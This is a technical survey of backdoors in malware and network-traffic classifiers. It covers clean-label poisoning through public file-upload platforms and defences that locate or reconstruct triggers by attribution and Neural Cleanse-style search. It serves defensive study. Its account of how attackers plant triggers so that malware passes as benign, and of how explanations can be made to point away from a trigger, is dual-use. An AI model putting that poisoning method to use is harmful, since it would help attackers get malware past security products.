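# Finding backdoor triggers in malware and network-traffic classifiers by saliency and by trigger reconstruction

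## Hidden triggers in malware and traffic classifiers

A backdoor is behaviour that someone plants in a machine-learning model and that appears only when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On other inputs, the model works as expected. Most backdoor research concerns image classifiers, and the main tools for finding triggers come from that work. One approach, saliency-based localization, looks for the trigger among the parts of an input that contribute most to a prediction. Another, trigger inversion, searches for the smallest change that sends many inputs to one class. An unusually small change suggests a backdoor.

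Security companies also use classifiers to separate malicious programs from harmless ones and hostile network traffic from ordinary traffic, which gives attackers an obvious motive to plant backdoors in them. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the closing account of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, gives the example of an intrusion-detection system trained on poisoned data, which an attacker can reliably get past by putting the trigger into his traffic. Whether the image tools would find such a trigger depends on how closely a program or a stream of traffic resembles an image, and in several respects the resemblance is poor.

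### How a backdoor gets into a retrained classifier

Malware changes constantly, so a classifier loses accuracy with age and its owner has to retrain it on fresh samples, many of them from strangers. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual pipeline. Anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform, which runs a pool of antivirus engines over it and attaches a label. Security companies then acquire the labelled files in bulk. Research datasets also draw on such platforms. Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025), in *EMBER2024*, took more than 3.2 million files from VirusTotal, which runs about 70 antivirus products on whatever its users upload. They labelled a file benign if no product flagged it in a scan at least 30 days after it first appeared, and malicious if five or more unrelated products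 did.

Suppose a company retrains on 100,000 such programs, half of them malicious. An attacker has submitted 1,000 harmless programs to the platform, all with the same unusual combination of version number in the file header and section size. The antivirus engines correctly label them benign. In the new training set, the combination occurs in those 1,000 benign programs and in no malicious ones, so the classifier learns to treat it as evidence that a program is benign. If the attacker later releases malware with the same combination, that evidence may outweigh the file's other features and lead the classifier to let it through.

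The trigger in this example is a set of feature-value pairs, {(*f*₁, *v*₁), …, (*f*ₖ, *v*ₖ)}. Applying it overwrites features *f*₁ to *f*ₖ of a sample with the values *v*₁ to *v*ₖ. Severi and colleagues define the attacker's goal relative to a classifier trained on clean data. The backdoored classifier should agree with the clean one on all ordinary inputs, but it should miss malware that carries the trigger while the clean one still detects it. This last condition distinguishes a backdoor from plain evasion, in which the attacker disguises a file well enough to fool a classifier that nobody has tampered with.

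Clean-label poisoning plants a backdoor through training samples whose labels are correct. Early image attacks changed the labels too. BadNets, which introduced backdoors to image recognition, added a small patch of bright pixels to some training images and altered their labels, as Severi, Boboila and colleagues (2023) recount in *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers*. The review *SoK* (2025) calls that a dirty-label strategy. A malware author who submits files to a public platform cannot use it, because antivirus engines assign the labels. He can only submit harmless programs, which the engines then label benign. Clean-label attacks also need more poisoned samples to work than dirty-label attacks do.

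Yang, Wang and colleagues reported in *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (September 2026) that small changes to a file can flip antivirus engines' verdicts, which puts wrong labels into training sets built on those verdicts. Clean-label poisoning therefore describes what an attacker can do without also corrupting the labels, and most research on malware backdoors still studies that setting.

Researchers usually measure an attack by its attack success rate, the share of triggered malicious samples that the model classifies as benign. Some count only samples that a clean model would have caught. In *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) poisoned 1% of a training set of 120,000 Windows programs, testing sixteen variants that differed in the trigger's values and in which benign samples carried it. The average attack success rate ranged from about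 6% to about 99% across the variants. Accuracy on clean test files stayed between 97.6% and 98.0%, so an owner who checked only accuracy could not have told the weakest variants from the strongest.

### Four kinds of input

Security classifiers take much more varied inputs than image classifiers, which take a grid of pixels. Four kinds of input recur in the experiments on backdoors.

The common format for Windows programs is the EMBER vector. *EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018) published eight groups of features from 1.1 million files. Five groups come from parsing the file and cover general facts such as its size, the header, the functions it imports from system libraries, the functions it exports, and the sections that hold its code and data. The other three need no parsing. They record how often each byte value occurs, how disordered the bytes are in different parts of the file, and some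 statistics about readable text. There is no limit to the number of possible function names, but a classifier needs a vector of fixed length, so EMBER hashes the names. A fixed mathematical rule assigns each imported function to one of 1,024 bins and each imported library to one of 256. Unrelated functions can land in the same bin. These bins made up more than half of the original vector's 2,351 entries. The second version had 2,381 entries, and Joyce and colleagues raised the number to 2,568 with features for digital signatures, parsing errors and other properties.

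Android apps have a simpler and much longer vector. *Drebin* (Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues, 2014) collected eight sets of text strings from each app. Four came from the manifest, the file in which an app declares the permissions and hardware it requests, and four came from the code, including network addresses and calls to sensitive system functions. Each distinct string across all the apps became one yes/no feature, about 545,000 in all. An app that sends text messages to premium numbers has a 1 for the SEND_SMS permission and for telephony hardware, and a 0 for nearly everything else. *LLM-Driven Feature-Level Adversarial Attacks on Android Malware Detectors* (2025) still describes this format as widely adopted.

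Traffic classifiers often work on flow records, which summarize connections without their content. In the experiments of Severi, Boboila and colleagues, the monitoring tool Zeek wrote one record per connection, with addresses, ports, protocol, duration, the number of packets and bytes in each direction, and a code for how the connection ended. The researchers grouped these records by 30-second window, internal machine and destination port, and gave the classifier a vector of summary statistics for each group. If a laptop opens twelve connections to one port within a window, the vector for that group holds the number of connections with each protocol and each end state, along with the sum, minimum and maximum of the packets, bytes and durations. It also holds two counts taken from all the laptop's traffic in that window, which are how many outside addresses and how many different ports it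 contacted.

Finally, a classifier can read a file's raw bytes and work out its own features. In 2018, Anderson and Roth compared MalConv, a neural network of this type, with decision trees trained on the EMBER vector. At a false-alarm rate below 0.1%, MalConv detected 92.2% of the malware in their test set and the decision trees detected about 93%. Raw bytes, like the pixels of an image, have an order in which neighbouring positions are related. The three vectors have no such order, and this difference matters for finding triggers.

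### Feature space, problem space and attribution

A program and the vector that describes it are different objects, and they are easy to confuse when reading about attacks. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) calls the set of real objects (programs, apps, captured traffic) the problem space *Z* and the set of vectors the feature space *X*. A feature mapping φ converts each object *z* into its vector *x*, so φ(*z*) = *x*.

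An analyst can save altered pixel values as an image, but generally cannot turn an altered feature vector back into a program. Suppose a trigger raises the value of one of the 1,024 bins for imported functions. The analyst cannot tell from the bin which function to look for, because many names share it. Adding an import to a program to reproduce the change also alters the number of imports and the distribution of bytes. Some vectors correspond to no program at all. A realizable trigger is one that someone can put into a real program or traffic stream without breaking it, and an experiment that edits only vectors does not establish that its trigger is realizable. Utomo and colleagues, for instance, changed only features that earlier work had treated as safe to modify, but they built no modified programs.

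Attribution assigns each feature a number for how much it contributed to one prediction. This takes no extra work with Drebin because its classifier is linear. It adds up one learned weight for each feature present in the app and flags the app if the sum exceeds a threshold, so those weights are the attributions. Arp and colleagues used the largest of them to explain each detection to the user.

Decision trees and neural networks combine features in more complicated ways, and for them the most common method in this field is SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). It borrows from game theory a rule for dividing a joint payoff among players. In outline, SHAP asks how the model's output changes when the value of one feature becomes known, and averages that change over the different sets of other features that might be known already. The results add up to the prediction,

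*f*(*x*) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ,

where φ₀ is the model's average output and φⱼ the contribution of feature *j*. (The φ's with subscripts are numbers and have nothing to do with the feature mapping.) Positive values push towards "malicious" and negative ones towards "benign".

Suppose a piece of malware carries the two-part trigger from the example above and φ₀ is zero. The figures here are invented, but the arithmetic is SHAP's. The file's suspicious imports contribute +1.6 and a scrambled section +0.9, so without the trigger the total would be 2.5, which corresponds to a 92% probability of malware. But the version number contributes −1.8 and the section size −2.0, which lowers the total to −1.3, or 21%, and the file passes as benign. The two trigger features have the largest attributions in absolute terms, so a defender who inspects the top of the list finds them. Saliency-based localization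 depends on the trigger features standing out in this way, which is not guaranteed. A feature that no attacker planted, such as a valid digital signature, could also have a large negative value.

### Three defenders

A defender's options depend on whether he has single inputs, a dataset or a trained model to examine. *Jigsaw Puzzle* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) sorts existing defences into these three categories.

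A defender with access to a classifier may want to know whether a suspicious input, such as a file the classifier has just labeled benign, carries a trigger. Saliency-based localization suits this case because it explains that one prediction and then examines the features that drove it. SHAP needs only the model's outputs on queried inputs, so in principle the defender can do this without access to the classifier's internals.

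The defender who holds the training data is typically the company that trains the model. It can try to remove the poisoned samples and retrain, but neither family of methods is designed mainly for this. Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues (2024) point out in *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* that this defender has one advantage in the clean-label setting, because all the poisoned samples must be among those labelled benign. However, it often lacks a reserve of data it can trust. They argue that checking images takes little effort, whereas checking programs or traffic for tampering takes expert analysis.

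Trigger inversion is for a defender who has only the finished model, with no suspicious file or training set, and wants to know whether it contains a backdoor. Reese and colleagues built the TrojAI program around this situation because many organizations get their models from vendors or open repositories and never see the training data. It is unclear how common the situation is in malware detection. Severi, Meyer and colleagues expect security companies to train their models in-house, or at least to keep control of the training software, but those companies' customers still have only the finished model. Trigger inversion is also harder to apply to malware detection because it was designed for models with many classes. Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues argue that methods which look for shortcuts between classes need finer labels than "benign" and "malicious". Yang, Chen and colleagues nevertheless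 ran one such method, Neural Cleanse, on a two-class Android classifier.

The division is not strict. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) describes NeuronInspect, which uses explanations of predictions to assess a whole model without reconstructing a trigger. A company that trains its own classifier can also be in all three positions in turn.

### Five assumptions

Saliency methods and trigger reconstruction methods both make assumptions about triggers and inputs that are reasonable for images, but five of these assumptions may not hold for programs and network traffic.

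1. The trigger is compact. SentiNet, an early saliency-based method for images, assumes a small local pattern with recognizable edges, according to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021). In an EMBER or Drebin vector the order of the features carries no such meaning, so "compact" can at most mean that the trigger uses few of them.

2. Features can be varied smoothly. Trigger inversion usually proceeds by many tiny adjustments, each of which improves the candidate a little. A pixel can become slightly brighter, but an app cannot request slightly more of a permission. Decision trees, which are common in security products, add a difficulty of their own: their output stays constant over a range of values and then jumps.

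3. Features can be changed freely. Someone who alters a program has to leave it working, and Utomo and colleagues kept only 17 of 2,381 features as candidates for a trigger. In the traffic experiments of Severi, Boboila and colleagues the attacker can add connections but cannot remove or modify existing ones. A search that ignores such limits may return a "trigger" that no real file or flow could carry.

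4. The trigger stands out from what the model legitimately learned. Neural Cleanse looks for a class that inputs can reach through an abnormally small change, as *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense* (2023) explains. But Reese and colleagues found that clean models also pick up shortcuts from their training data, and some of these amount to natural triggers, small changes that flip many inputs although nobody has poisoned the model. An attacker can narrow the gap from the other side by building the trigger from features on which the model already relies, as in the explanation-guided attack of Severi, Meyer and colleagues.

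5. The trigger works on every input. *Februus* (2019), a method that removes triggers from images, states this as its threat model: one trigger that sends any input to one label. Yang, Chen and colleagues doubt that a malware author would want so much. He gains little from protecting other people's malware, and their attack trains the classifier to respond to the trigger only in the author's own programs.

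## Locating a trigger by the features that drive a prediction

Saliency-based localization relies mainly on the first and last of these assumptions. If the trigger is compact, an explanation of a single prediction may isolate it. If the trigger works on every input, a defender can check the finding by copying the isolated part into other inputs and seeing whether their predictions change. Three methods from 2018 and 2019 apply explanations to backdoored image classifiers, but only one includes this copying step.

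### Three methods for images

*SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) checks single images as a network classifies them. It first computes a heatmap with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients in the network's last layers to estimate how strongly each area of the image supports the predicted class. It then keeps the areas above 15% of the maximum intensity. On a photograph of a face with a trigger in the corner, these areas may include the face as well as the trigger. SentiNet therefore computes heatmaps for other plausible classes and subtracts them, which should leave only the area that supports the suspicious prediction.

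SentiNet then pastes this area onto clean test images (100 in the experiments) and counts how many the network now assigns to the suspicious class. A large harmless object could also change many predictions by covering what was in the picture. To account for this, SentiNet fills the same area with random noise, pastes that onto the test images as well, and records the network's average confidence. Both numbers tend to be high for a trigger, because the patch changes most predictions but noise of the same shape leaves the network confident. SentiNet fits a curve around the pairs of numbers it gets from clean images and flags inputs that fall well outside it.

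A planted trigger fooled a face-recognition network on 368 of 400 photographs. SentiNet caught 365 of these and raised one false alarm on 400 clean photographs. It did less well on a road-sign detector that mistook stop signs with a yellow flower for warning signs. There it caught 114 of the 134 images that fooled the detector and wrongly flagged 19 of 145 clean ones. Chou and colleagues attribute the difference to the second network's coarser heatmaps. Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2022), in *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning*, later ran SentiNet on another image dataset, CIFAR-10. For ordinary backdoors, SentiNet's measurements separated triggered from clean images with at least 97% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

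*Februus* also starts from a Grad-CAM heatmap, but it repairs every incoming image without first checking for a trigger. It cuts out the most influential area, uses a generative network to fill in what probably belongs there, and passes the repaired image to the classifier. Filling in the area is necessary because cutting alone lowered accuracy by as much as 10%. The defender sets the size of the cut in advance, choosing the largest that lowers accuracy on held-out images by less than 2%.

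On four datasets of objects, traffic signs and faces, Februus reduced the share of triggered images classified as the attacker's target class from 100% to between 0% and 0.25%. Accuracy on clean images fell by 0.07 to 1.65 percentage points. Februus was less effective against a backdoor that responded to the trigger only in photographs of 50 out of 170 people, reducing the attack success rate from 97.95% to 15.24%.

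SentiNet and Februus can only find a trigger in an input that contains it. Huang, Alzantot and Srivastava (2019), in *NeuronInspect*, set out to examine a finished network with clean images alone. For each output class, they computed a map of the pixels that would raise that class's score. They expected the map for the attacker's class to look odd even without the trigger, and measured this in three ways. The map should highlight little in total, the highlighted pixels should lie together, and the pattern should hardly change from one image to the next. A weighted sum of the three measurements gives each class *c* a score *s*, with low scores suspicious, and the anomaly index compares that score with the other classes:

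index(*c*) = |*s*(*c*) − median| / MAD.

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance of the class scores from their median. An index above 2 for a class that scores below the median counts as a sign of a backdoor.

For handwritten digits, with ten classes, the clean network had an index of 1.77 and four backdoored ones ranged from 3.64 to 6.67. For traffic signs, with 43 classes, the clean network had an index of 1.34 and twenty backdoored ones ranged from 3.04 to 4.03, and the method identified the correct class in all twenty. Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs triggers, missed five of those twenty, all with large triggers, and took about ten times as long. But Huang and colleagues list only one clean network per dataset, far too few to estimate the false-alarm rate, and the clean digit network's index was not far below the threshold.

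The index also breaks down when there are only two classes. Suppose "benign" scores 3 and "malicious" scores 9. The median is 6, both classes lie 3 away from it, the MAD is 3, and both get an index of 1. Any other two unequal scores give the same result, so no two-class malware classifier could ever reach the threshold. The defender would need other models to compare with instead of other classes. (Reese and colleagues list a detector based on anomalous attribution patterns among the TrojAI program's methods.)

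### The copy-and-flip test

Februus is hard to adapt to malware classifiers for a different reason. Replacing a file's strongest benign evidence with typical values would change the verdict to "malicious" for a triggered file, but also for many harmless files, because their verdicts rest on benign evidence too. SentiNet's procedure is a better candidate because it tests whether the same evidence also changes the verdict on other files.

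For a feature vector, the defender might start with a suspect file *x* that the classifier has labelled benign and *N* malware samples that the classifier detects correctly.

1. Compute the attribution of every feature of *x*.
2. Take the set *S* of the *k* features that push hardest towards "benign".
3. In each malware vector, overwrite the features in *S* with the suspect's values and leave the rest alone.
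4. Classify the altered vectors. The flip rate is the number now labelled benign, divided by *N*.

Like SentiNet, this copy-and-flip test needs controls. One control is to put neutral values into the same *k* features. With 43 classes, covering a stop sign may change the prediction to any of the other 42, and SentiNet counts only the images that land in the suspicious class. A malware classifier, however, labels a file benign whenever it no longer looks malicious, so the verdict can flip without any trigger if the copied values happen to overwrite the malware's own suspicious features.

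The other control is to repeat the test with files known to be harmless. This is necessary because the flip rate depends on *k*. If *k* equals the total number of features, the altered vector is the suspect's own vector, which the classifier labels benign by assumption, so the flip rate is 100% for every file. A flip rate is therefore informative only at a small *k* and when compared with the rates that harmless files produce at the same *k*. For Android apps, Noppel and colleagues settled on ten as the number of features an analyst can easily examine.

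### A ten-feature example

Take the invented file from before, malware whose version number and section size form the trigger. Suppose the classifier uses ten features and simply adds up their contributions, with a total above zero meaning "malicious". The suspect's contributions are:

| Feature | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Section size (trigger) | −2.0 |
| Version number (trigger) | −1.8 |
| Readable text | −0.4 |
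| Exported functions | −0.3 |
| File size | +0.1 |
| Number of sections | +0.1 |
| Digital signature (none) | +0.2 |
| Build date | +0.3 |
| Scrambled section | +0.9 |
| Suspicious imports | +1.6 |
| **Total** | **−1.3** |

The defender sets *k* to 2 and copies the suspect's section size and version number into five known pieces of malware. File A scores 2.5, of which its own section size contributes 0.0 and its version number +0.1. The suspect's values contribute −3.8 instead, so the score falls to 2.5 − 0.1 − 3.8 = −1.4 and the file passes as benign. For comparison, the defender also puts neutral values into the same two features, and repeats the whole test with a harmless program whose two strongest features are a valid digital signature (−1.4) and its readable text (−0.7).

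| Malware | Original score | Suspect's two values | Neutral values | Harmless program's two values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.5 | −1.4 | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| B | 3.1 | −1.1 | 2.7 | 0.6 |
| C | 1.2 | −2.4 | 1.4 | −1.0 |
| D | 4.6 | 0.5 | 4.3 | 2.0 |
| E | 2.4 | −1.3 | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| **Flip rate** | | **80%** | **0%** | **20%** |

The suspect's values flip four files out of five and the neutral values flip none, so the effect comes from the suspect's values and not from whatever they replaced. The harmless program's values flip only file C, which the classifier had barely detected. In practice, the defender would need many harmless programs and far more than five pieces of malware to establish that a flip rate of 80% is unusual.

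The result is quite sensitive to *k*. Copying only the section size flips only file C, so the suspect looks no worse than the harmless program. With *k* = 3, the readable text is copied along with the trigger, and all five files flip. A trigger spread over dozens of features would be even harder to find, because none of those features need rank near the top.

### No neighbours

On an image, the heatmap only has to find roughly the right place, because a sticker covers many adjacent pixels and a mask over most of them will probably capture the trigger. In a feature vector, the attribution has to identify each trigger feature separately. In the example, missing one of the two trigger features lowered the flip rate from 80% to 20%.

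The vector also lacks the structure that the image methods use to find a region. Grad-CAM computes its heatmap from layers that preserve the layout of the image, and NeuronInspect's second measurement compares each pixel with its neighbors. Reordering the columns of an EMBER or Drebin vector before training would change that measurement without changing what the features mean. Noppel and colleagues had this problem when they moved from images to Drebin features, so they explained the predictions with plain gradients instead.

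### Compared with what?

An attribution is always relative to a reference input, called the baseline, which stands for the features being absent. If a classifier adds up one term *g* per feature, the attribution of feature *j* with value *x*ⱼ and baseline value *b*ⱼ is

φⱼ = *g*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) − *g*ⱼ(*b*ⱼ).

A black image is a common baseline for photographs, and a black pixel can be treated as missing information. Many features of programs have no value that can be treated this way. *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (Haug, Zürn and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a category coded 0, 1, 2 or 3, where 0 is one of the categories, not a marker for a missing one.

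This can hide a trigger. Suppose the version number in the example's trigger is 0. Its contribution of −1.8 came from a comparison with ordinary files. If the defender uses 0 as the baseline for that feature, the suspect file has the same value as the baseline, so the contribution is zero. The −1.8 moves into the constant φ₀, so the attributions still add up to −1.3 and the total doesn't reveal the problem. But the two strongest features are now the section size and the readable text. Copying them into the five pieces of malware flips only file C, the same result as for the harmless program.

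According to *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021), a constant baseline can lead to too little attribution for features whose values lie close to it and too much for those far from it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the zero baseline "often pathological" but reports that it is still the default in many implementations. For integrated gradients, a widely used method, *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) found that an all-zero baseline generally did worse than one made of each feature's minimum value. Drebin is a partial exception because a 0 there means that the app lacks the feature, so the all-zero baseline represents an app with none of the features.

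Haug and colleagues measured how much the choice of baseline matters for tabular data. They computed attributions on five datasets with four methods and several baselines, replaced the top-ranked features with noise, and recorded how far the classifier's performance fell. A good ranking should cause a large drop. Baselines drawn from the training data generally worked well. Two others, random values from each feature's range and the most distant sample in the data, often did not clearly outperform a random baseline. No baseline was best in every case. KernelSHAP, one version of SHAP, did worse as the number of features grew. The widest dataset had 561 features, less than a quarter of the number in an EMBER vector.

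There is no agreed remedy. In *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025) look for a neutral input on the boundary between the classes. For finding triggers, a sample of detected malware seems a more natural baseline. The attributions then add up to the difference between the suspect's score and a detected file's score, which the copy-and-flip test is meant to reproduce. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* mentions baselines of this kind, chosen so that the model's output for them is meaningful. A defender could also run the test with several baselines and look for features that rank highly under all of them.

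### Copied values that contradict the rest

Pasting a patch onto a photograph produces another photograph, but copying feature values may produce a vector that corresponds to no program. For example, the section size copied from the suspect might exceed the total size of the malware file that receives it. Copying the harmless program's valid signature is a worse problem, because a signature is valid only for the contents of one particular file.

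The classifier will still return a score for such a vector, but nothing in its training determines what that score should be. *Walling up Backdoors in Intrusion Detection Systems* (Bachl, Hartl and colleagues, 2019) discusses the same problem for partial dependence plots. To draw one, an analyst sets a single feature to a value *w* in every sample of a dataset, averages the model's predictions, and repeats this for other values of *w*. This is in effect the copy-and-flip test for one feature at a time, without a suspect file to supply the value. Because some of the altered samples could hardly occur, Bachl and colleagues also drew a second kind of plot, which averages only over samples whose value is already close to *w*. A defender could similarly copy values only into malware that resembles the suspect file in related features, such as file size, but may find little such malware if the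 trigger is unusual.

If an impossible feature vector flips the prediction, the defender still learns that the classifier gives the copied values great weight, even though the trigger may not be possible in a real file or real traffic.

### Features with names

Applying saliency to malware and network traffic also has an advantage over applying it to images. A heatmap shows where to look in a picture, but the top features here are specific properties, such as a section size, a requested permission or a packet count, and an analyst who knows the field can judge whether they ought to matter.

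Bachl and colleagues planted a backdoor in a neural network and a random forest (a collection of decision trees), training both on public datasets with more than two million flows each. The trigger was a slight variation in the time-to-live (TTL) values of the packets in one flow. TTL is a counter in each packet that stops it from circulating forever. The network's partial dependence plot for TTL variation had a deep notch at certain small values, where the average prediction dropped towards "normal traffic". An analyst would find this strange, because TTL hardly ever varies within an ordinary flow and a little variation shouldn't make traffic look safe.

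The plots for the average TTL also looked strange, although nobody had tampered with that feature. The attack traffic and the normal traffic in the datasets happened to have different TTL values, and the classifiers had learned to use the difference. A feature's name can therefore help an analyst recognize that a model relies on something it should not, but it doesn't show whether someone planted that reliance or it arose by accident from the data. Bachl and colleagues point out that attackers could exploit either kind, which is a reason to fix both.

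### Tests on malware, apps and network traffic

Little published work seems to have tried this kind of localization on security classifiers. Utomo and colleagues (October 2026) list the defences that earlier studies proposed or tested against clean-label backdoors in malware classifiers. These include outlier detection, clustering, disagreement between several models and nested training, but no method that localizes a trigger by attribution. SHAP appears in this literature mostly as a tool that attackers use to choose the trigger's features. *CatBack* (2025) reports only a few studies of backdoors in any kind of tabular data.

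The closest experiment is in *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (2026). Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues trained a small neural network on about 1.9 million network flows from simulated attacks on a small company, with 121 features per flow. They planted a trigger in 1% of the data by setting the maximum TTL to 66, whereas ordinary flows had 62 to 64. They changed the labels of the poisoned malicious flows to "benign", so this was not a clean-label attack.

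The researchers computed attributions for all the flows that the network labelled benign, rather than starting from one suspect, and grouped flows with similar attributions into two main clusters. The maximum TTL had the largest difference in average contribution between the clusters, and its value was 66 in all 3,233 flows of the smaller one. When the researchers inserted this value into clean flows, as in the copying step of the test above, the network's accuracy on malicious flows fell from 91.34% to 5.19%. In a second experiment, with a trigger made of the maximum and minimum TTL, the same steps recovered both values, and accuracy on malicious flows fell from 90.91% to zero.

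This is good evidence that attributions can lead to a trigger in tabular data and that copying the values can confirm it. However, the conditions were favourable because the trigger had only one or two features and a value that ordinary flows never took, so a simple count of TTL values might also have exposed it. Høyheim and colleagues planted the backdoor themselves and used a single synthetic dataset. They note that the clusters were less distinct with two trigger features than with one, and that their method cannot tell a backdoor from strong overfitting. The method also needs data in which the trigger occurs often enough to form a cluster, so it suits a company that holds its training set better than an analyst with one suspicious file.

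*PCAP-Backdoor* (2025) describes a harder case, in which backdooring a traffic classifier requires poisoning only benign traffic, at 1% of the training data or less. Clustering the networks' internal activations did not easily detect these backdoors. Clustering attributions might do better, but Høyheim and colleagues tested it only on data with changed labels. Explanations can also be unreliable if the attacker controls the training. Noppel and colleagues produced backdoored models, including an Android malware classifier, whose explanations pointed away from the trigger.

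## Reconstructing a trigger by searching for the smallest change

Saliency-based localization usually needs a suspicious input, or a dataset in which the trigger occurs often enough to stand out. Trigger inversion needs only the trained classifier and some clean inputs that the defender has.

### The Neural Cleanse search

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced this approach. Suppose an attacker has trained a traffic-sign classifier to label any sign with a white 4 × 4 pixel square in the corner as a speed limit. Making a clean classifier give every sign that label would require redrawing much of each sign, but in the backdoored classifier changing 16 pixels is enough. The smallest change that moves all inputs into the attacker's class is therefore no larger than the trigger, while the smallest change for any other class should be much larger.

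To look for this change, the defender describes a candidate trigger by a pattern Δ, which holds a colour for every pixel, and a mask *m*, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel. Applying the candidate to an image *x* gives

*x*′ = (1 − *m*) · *x* + *m* · Δ.

Where the mask is 1, the pattern replaces the pixel. Where it is 0, the pixel stays as it was, and a value of 0.25 mixes in a quarter of the pattern. For a suspected target class *t*, the defender then looks for the mask and pattern that minimize

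ℓ(*t*, *f*(*x*′)) + λ · |*m*|

over a set of clean images. The first term is the classification loss, which is large when the network *f* gives class *t* a low probability. The second term is the sum of all the mask values, so a patch that fully replaces 16 pixels has size 16. The weight λ sets how much a large mask costs, and Wang and colleagues adjust it during the search so that more than 99% of the clean images still end up in class *t*.

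Real triggers of this kind either replace a pixel or leave it alone. Mask values between 0 and 1 only let the gradient-based search move in small steps. In principle, the formula also fits a feature vector, with one mask value per feature. For the invented malware trigger made of a version number and a section size, a perfect search would return a mask with ones for those two features and zeros for the rest.

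### An outlier among the classes

The defender doesn't know which class the attacker chose, so he repeats the search for every class and compares the resulting sizes. Neural Cleanse scores each class by

index = |size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD),

where the MAD is again the median distance from the median. The constant makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution. The threshold is again 2, and only outliers on the small side count.

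In an invented example, a digit classifier's ten reconstructed triggers have sizes 12, 60, 66, 70, 74, 78, 80, 84, 90 and 95. The median is 76 and the MAD is 9, so the denominator is 13.3. The class with size 12 has an index of 64 / 13.3 = 4.8. The class with the next smallest trigger, 60, has an index of 1.2 and is not flagged.

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored networks. They poisoned four themselves, following BadNets, and got the other two from the inventors of an attack that designs its trigger to excite particular neurons. All six had an index above 3, and the clean versions all had one below 2. The clean sample is small, with only five different networks, because the last two attacks started from the same one.

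| Network | Classes | Size of planted trigger | Size of reconstructed trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 16 | 12.0 |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 16 | 14.7 |
| Faces (YouTube) | 1,283 | 25 | 22.8 |
| Faces (PubFig) | 65 | 576 | 171.1 |
| Faces, square trigger (neuron attack) | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311.2 |
| Faces, watermark trigger (neuron attack) | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574.2 |

The reconstructed triggers all flipped more than 97.5% of images, slightly more than the planted ones did. In the first four networks they also appeared in the right place, but in the last two they appeared elsewhere in the image and looked different. Wang and colleagues give two reasons for such mismatches. A network may not learn the trigger's exact shape and colour, and the penalty on size removes any unnecessary pixels. Trigger inversion thus finds the smallest change that sets off the backdoor, which may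 differ from what the attacker planted. For malware, this makes named features less of an advantage, since an analyst who reads off a reconstructed section size and version number cannot be sure that the attacker's files contain them.

The test also flagged 23 classes that no backdoor targeted in the YouTube network and one in the square-trigger network. Wang and colleagues don't consider this a serious problem, because those classes are easier to reach than the others and the owner may want to know that.

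### Two classes are too few

On a malware classifier, with its two classes, the outlier test fails for the same reason as NeuronInspect's. Both trigger sizes lie the same distance *d* from their median, and the MAD is *d* too, so both classes get an index of

*d* / (1.4826 × *d*) = 0.67.

If the smallest change towards "benign" involves 2 features and the smallest change towards "malicious" involves 200, the index is 0.67. It is also 0.67 if the changes involve 99 and 100 features. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) proved this formally in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* and concluded that Neural Cleanse would pass any two-class model as clean, whether or not it had a backdoor.

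A third class doesn't help much. The MAD of three sizes is the smaller of the two gaps between neighbouring sizes, so the index depends on whether two of them are close together. A clean model with sizes 60, 70 and 72 has a MAD of 2 and an index of 10 / 2.97 = 3.4, well above the threshold. The test needs enough clean classes to establish an ordinary size.

Qiu and colleagues also found failures on image networks with many classes. They trained a clean and a backdoored version of four large networks on each of two datasets, one of objects and one of traffic signs. The backdoor trigger covered 3.5% of the image and worked more than 99% of the time. Neural Cleanse classified both versions correctly in only one of the eight combinations of network and dataset. In two it flagged both versions, and in the other five it flagged neither. In deeper networks, the reconstructed trigger looked more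 like objects of the target class and less like the planted patch. One clean and one backdoored network per combination are too few to estimate error rates, but the triggers were exactly the kind Neural Cleanse was designed for.

### Clean models as the yardstick

Neural Cleanse compares classes because the defender doesn't know the attacker's target, but in malware detection he does, since malware authors want their files to pass as benign. The defender therefore needs only one search, for the smallest change that makes the model classify detected malware as benign. He can compare the size of that change with the sizes the same search finds on clean models for the same task. The outlier test then compares models instead of classes, so the two-class proof no longer applies.

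Suppose nine clean classifiers give reconstructed triggers of 8, 9, 9, 10, 11, 11, 12, 13 and 14 features. The median is 11, the MAD is 2 and the denominator is 2.97. A suspect classifier whose reconstructed trigger has three features has an index of 8 / 2.97 = 2.7, which is above the threshold. One whose trigger has six features has an index of 1.7 and is not flagged.

The nine clean classifiers are hard to get. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025), a paper on language models, objects that a defender who has a clean model for the domain could use that model instead. This objection is weaker for malware, where a customer might train a mediocre classifier on public data and still prefer to buy a good one. But attackers can submit files to the upload platforms that supply public datasets, so the customer cannot be sure that the reference models are clean.

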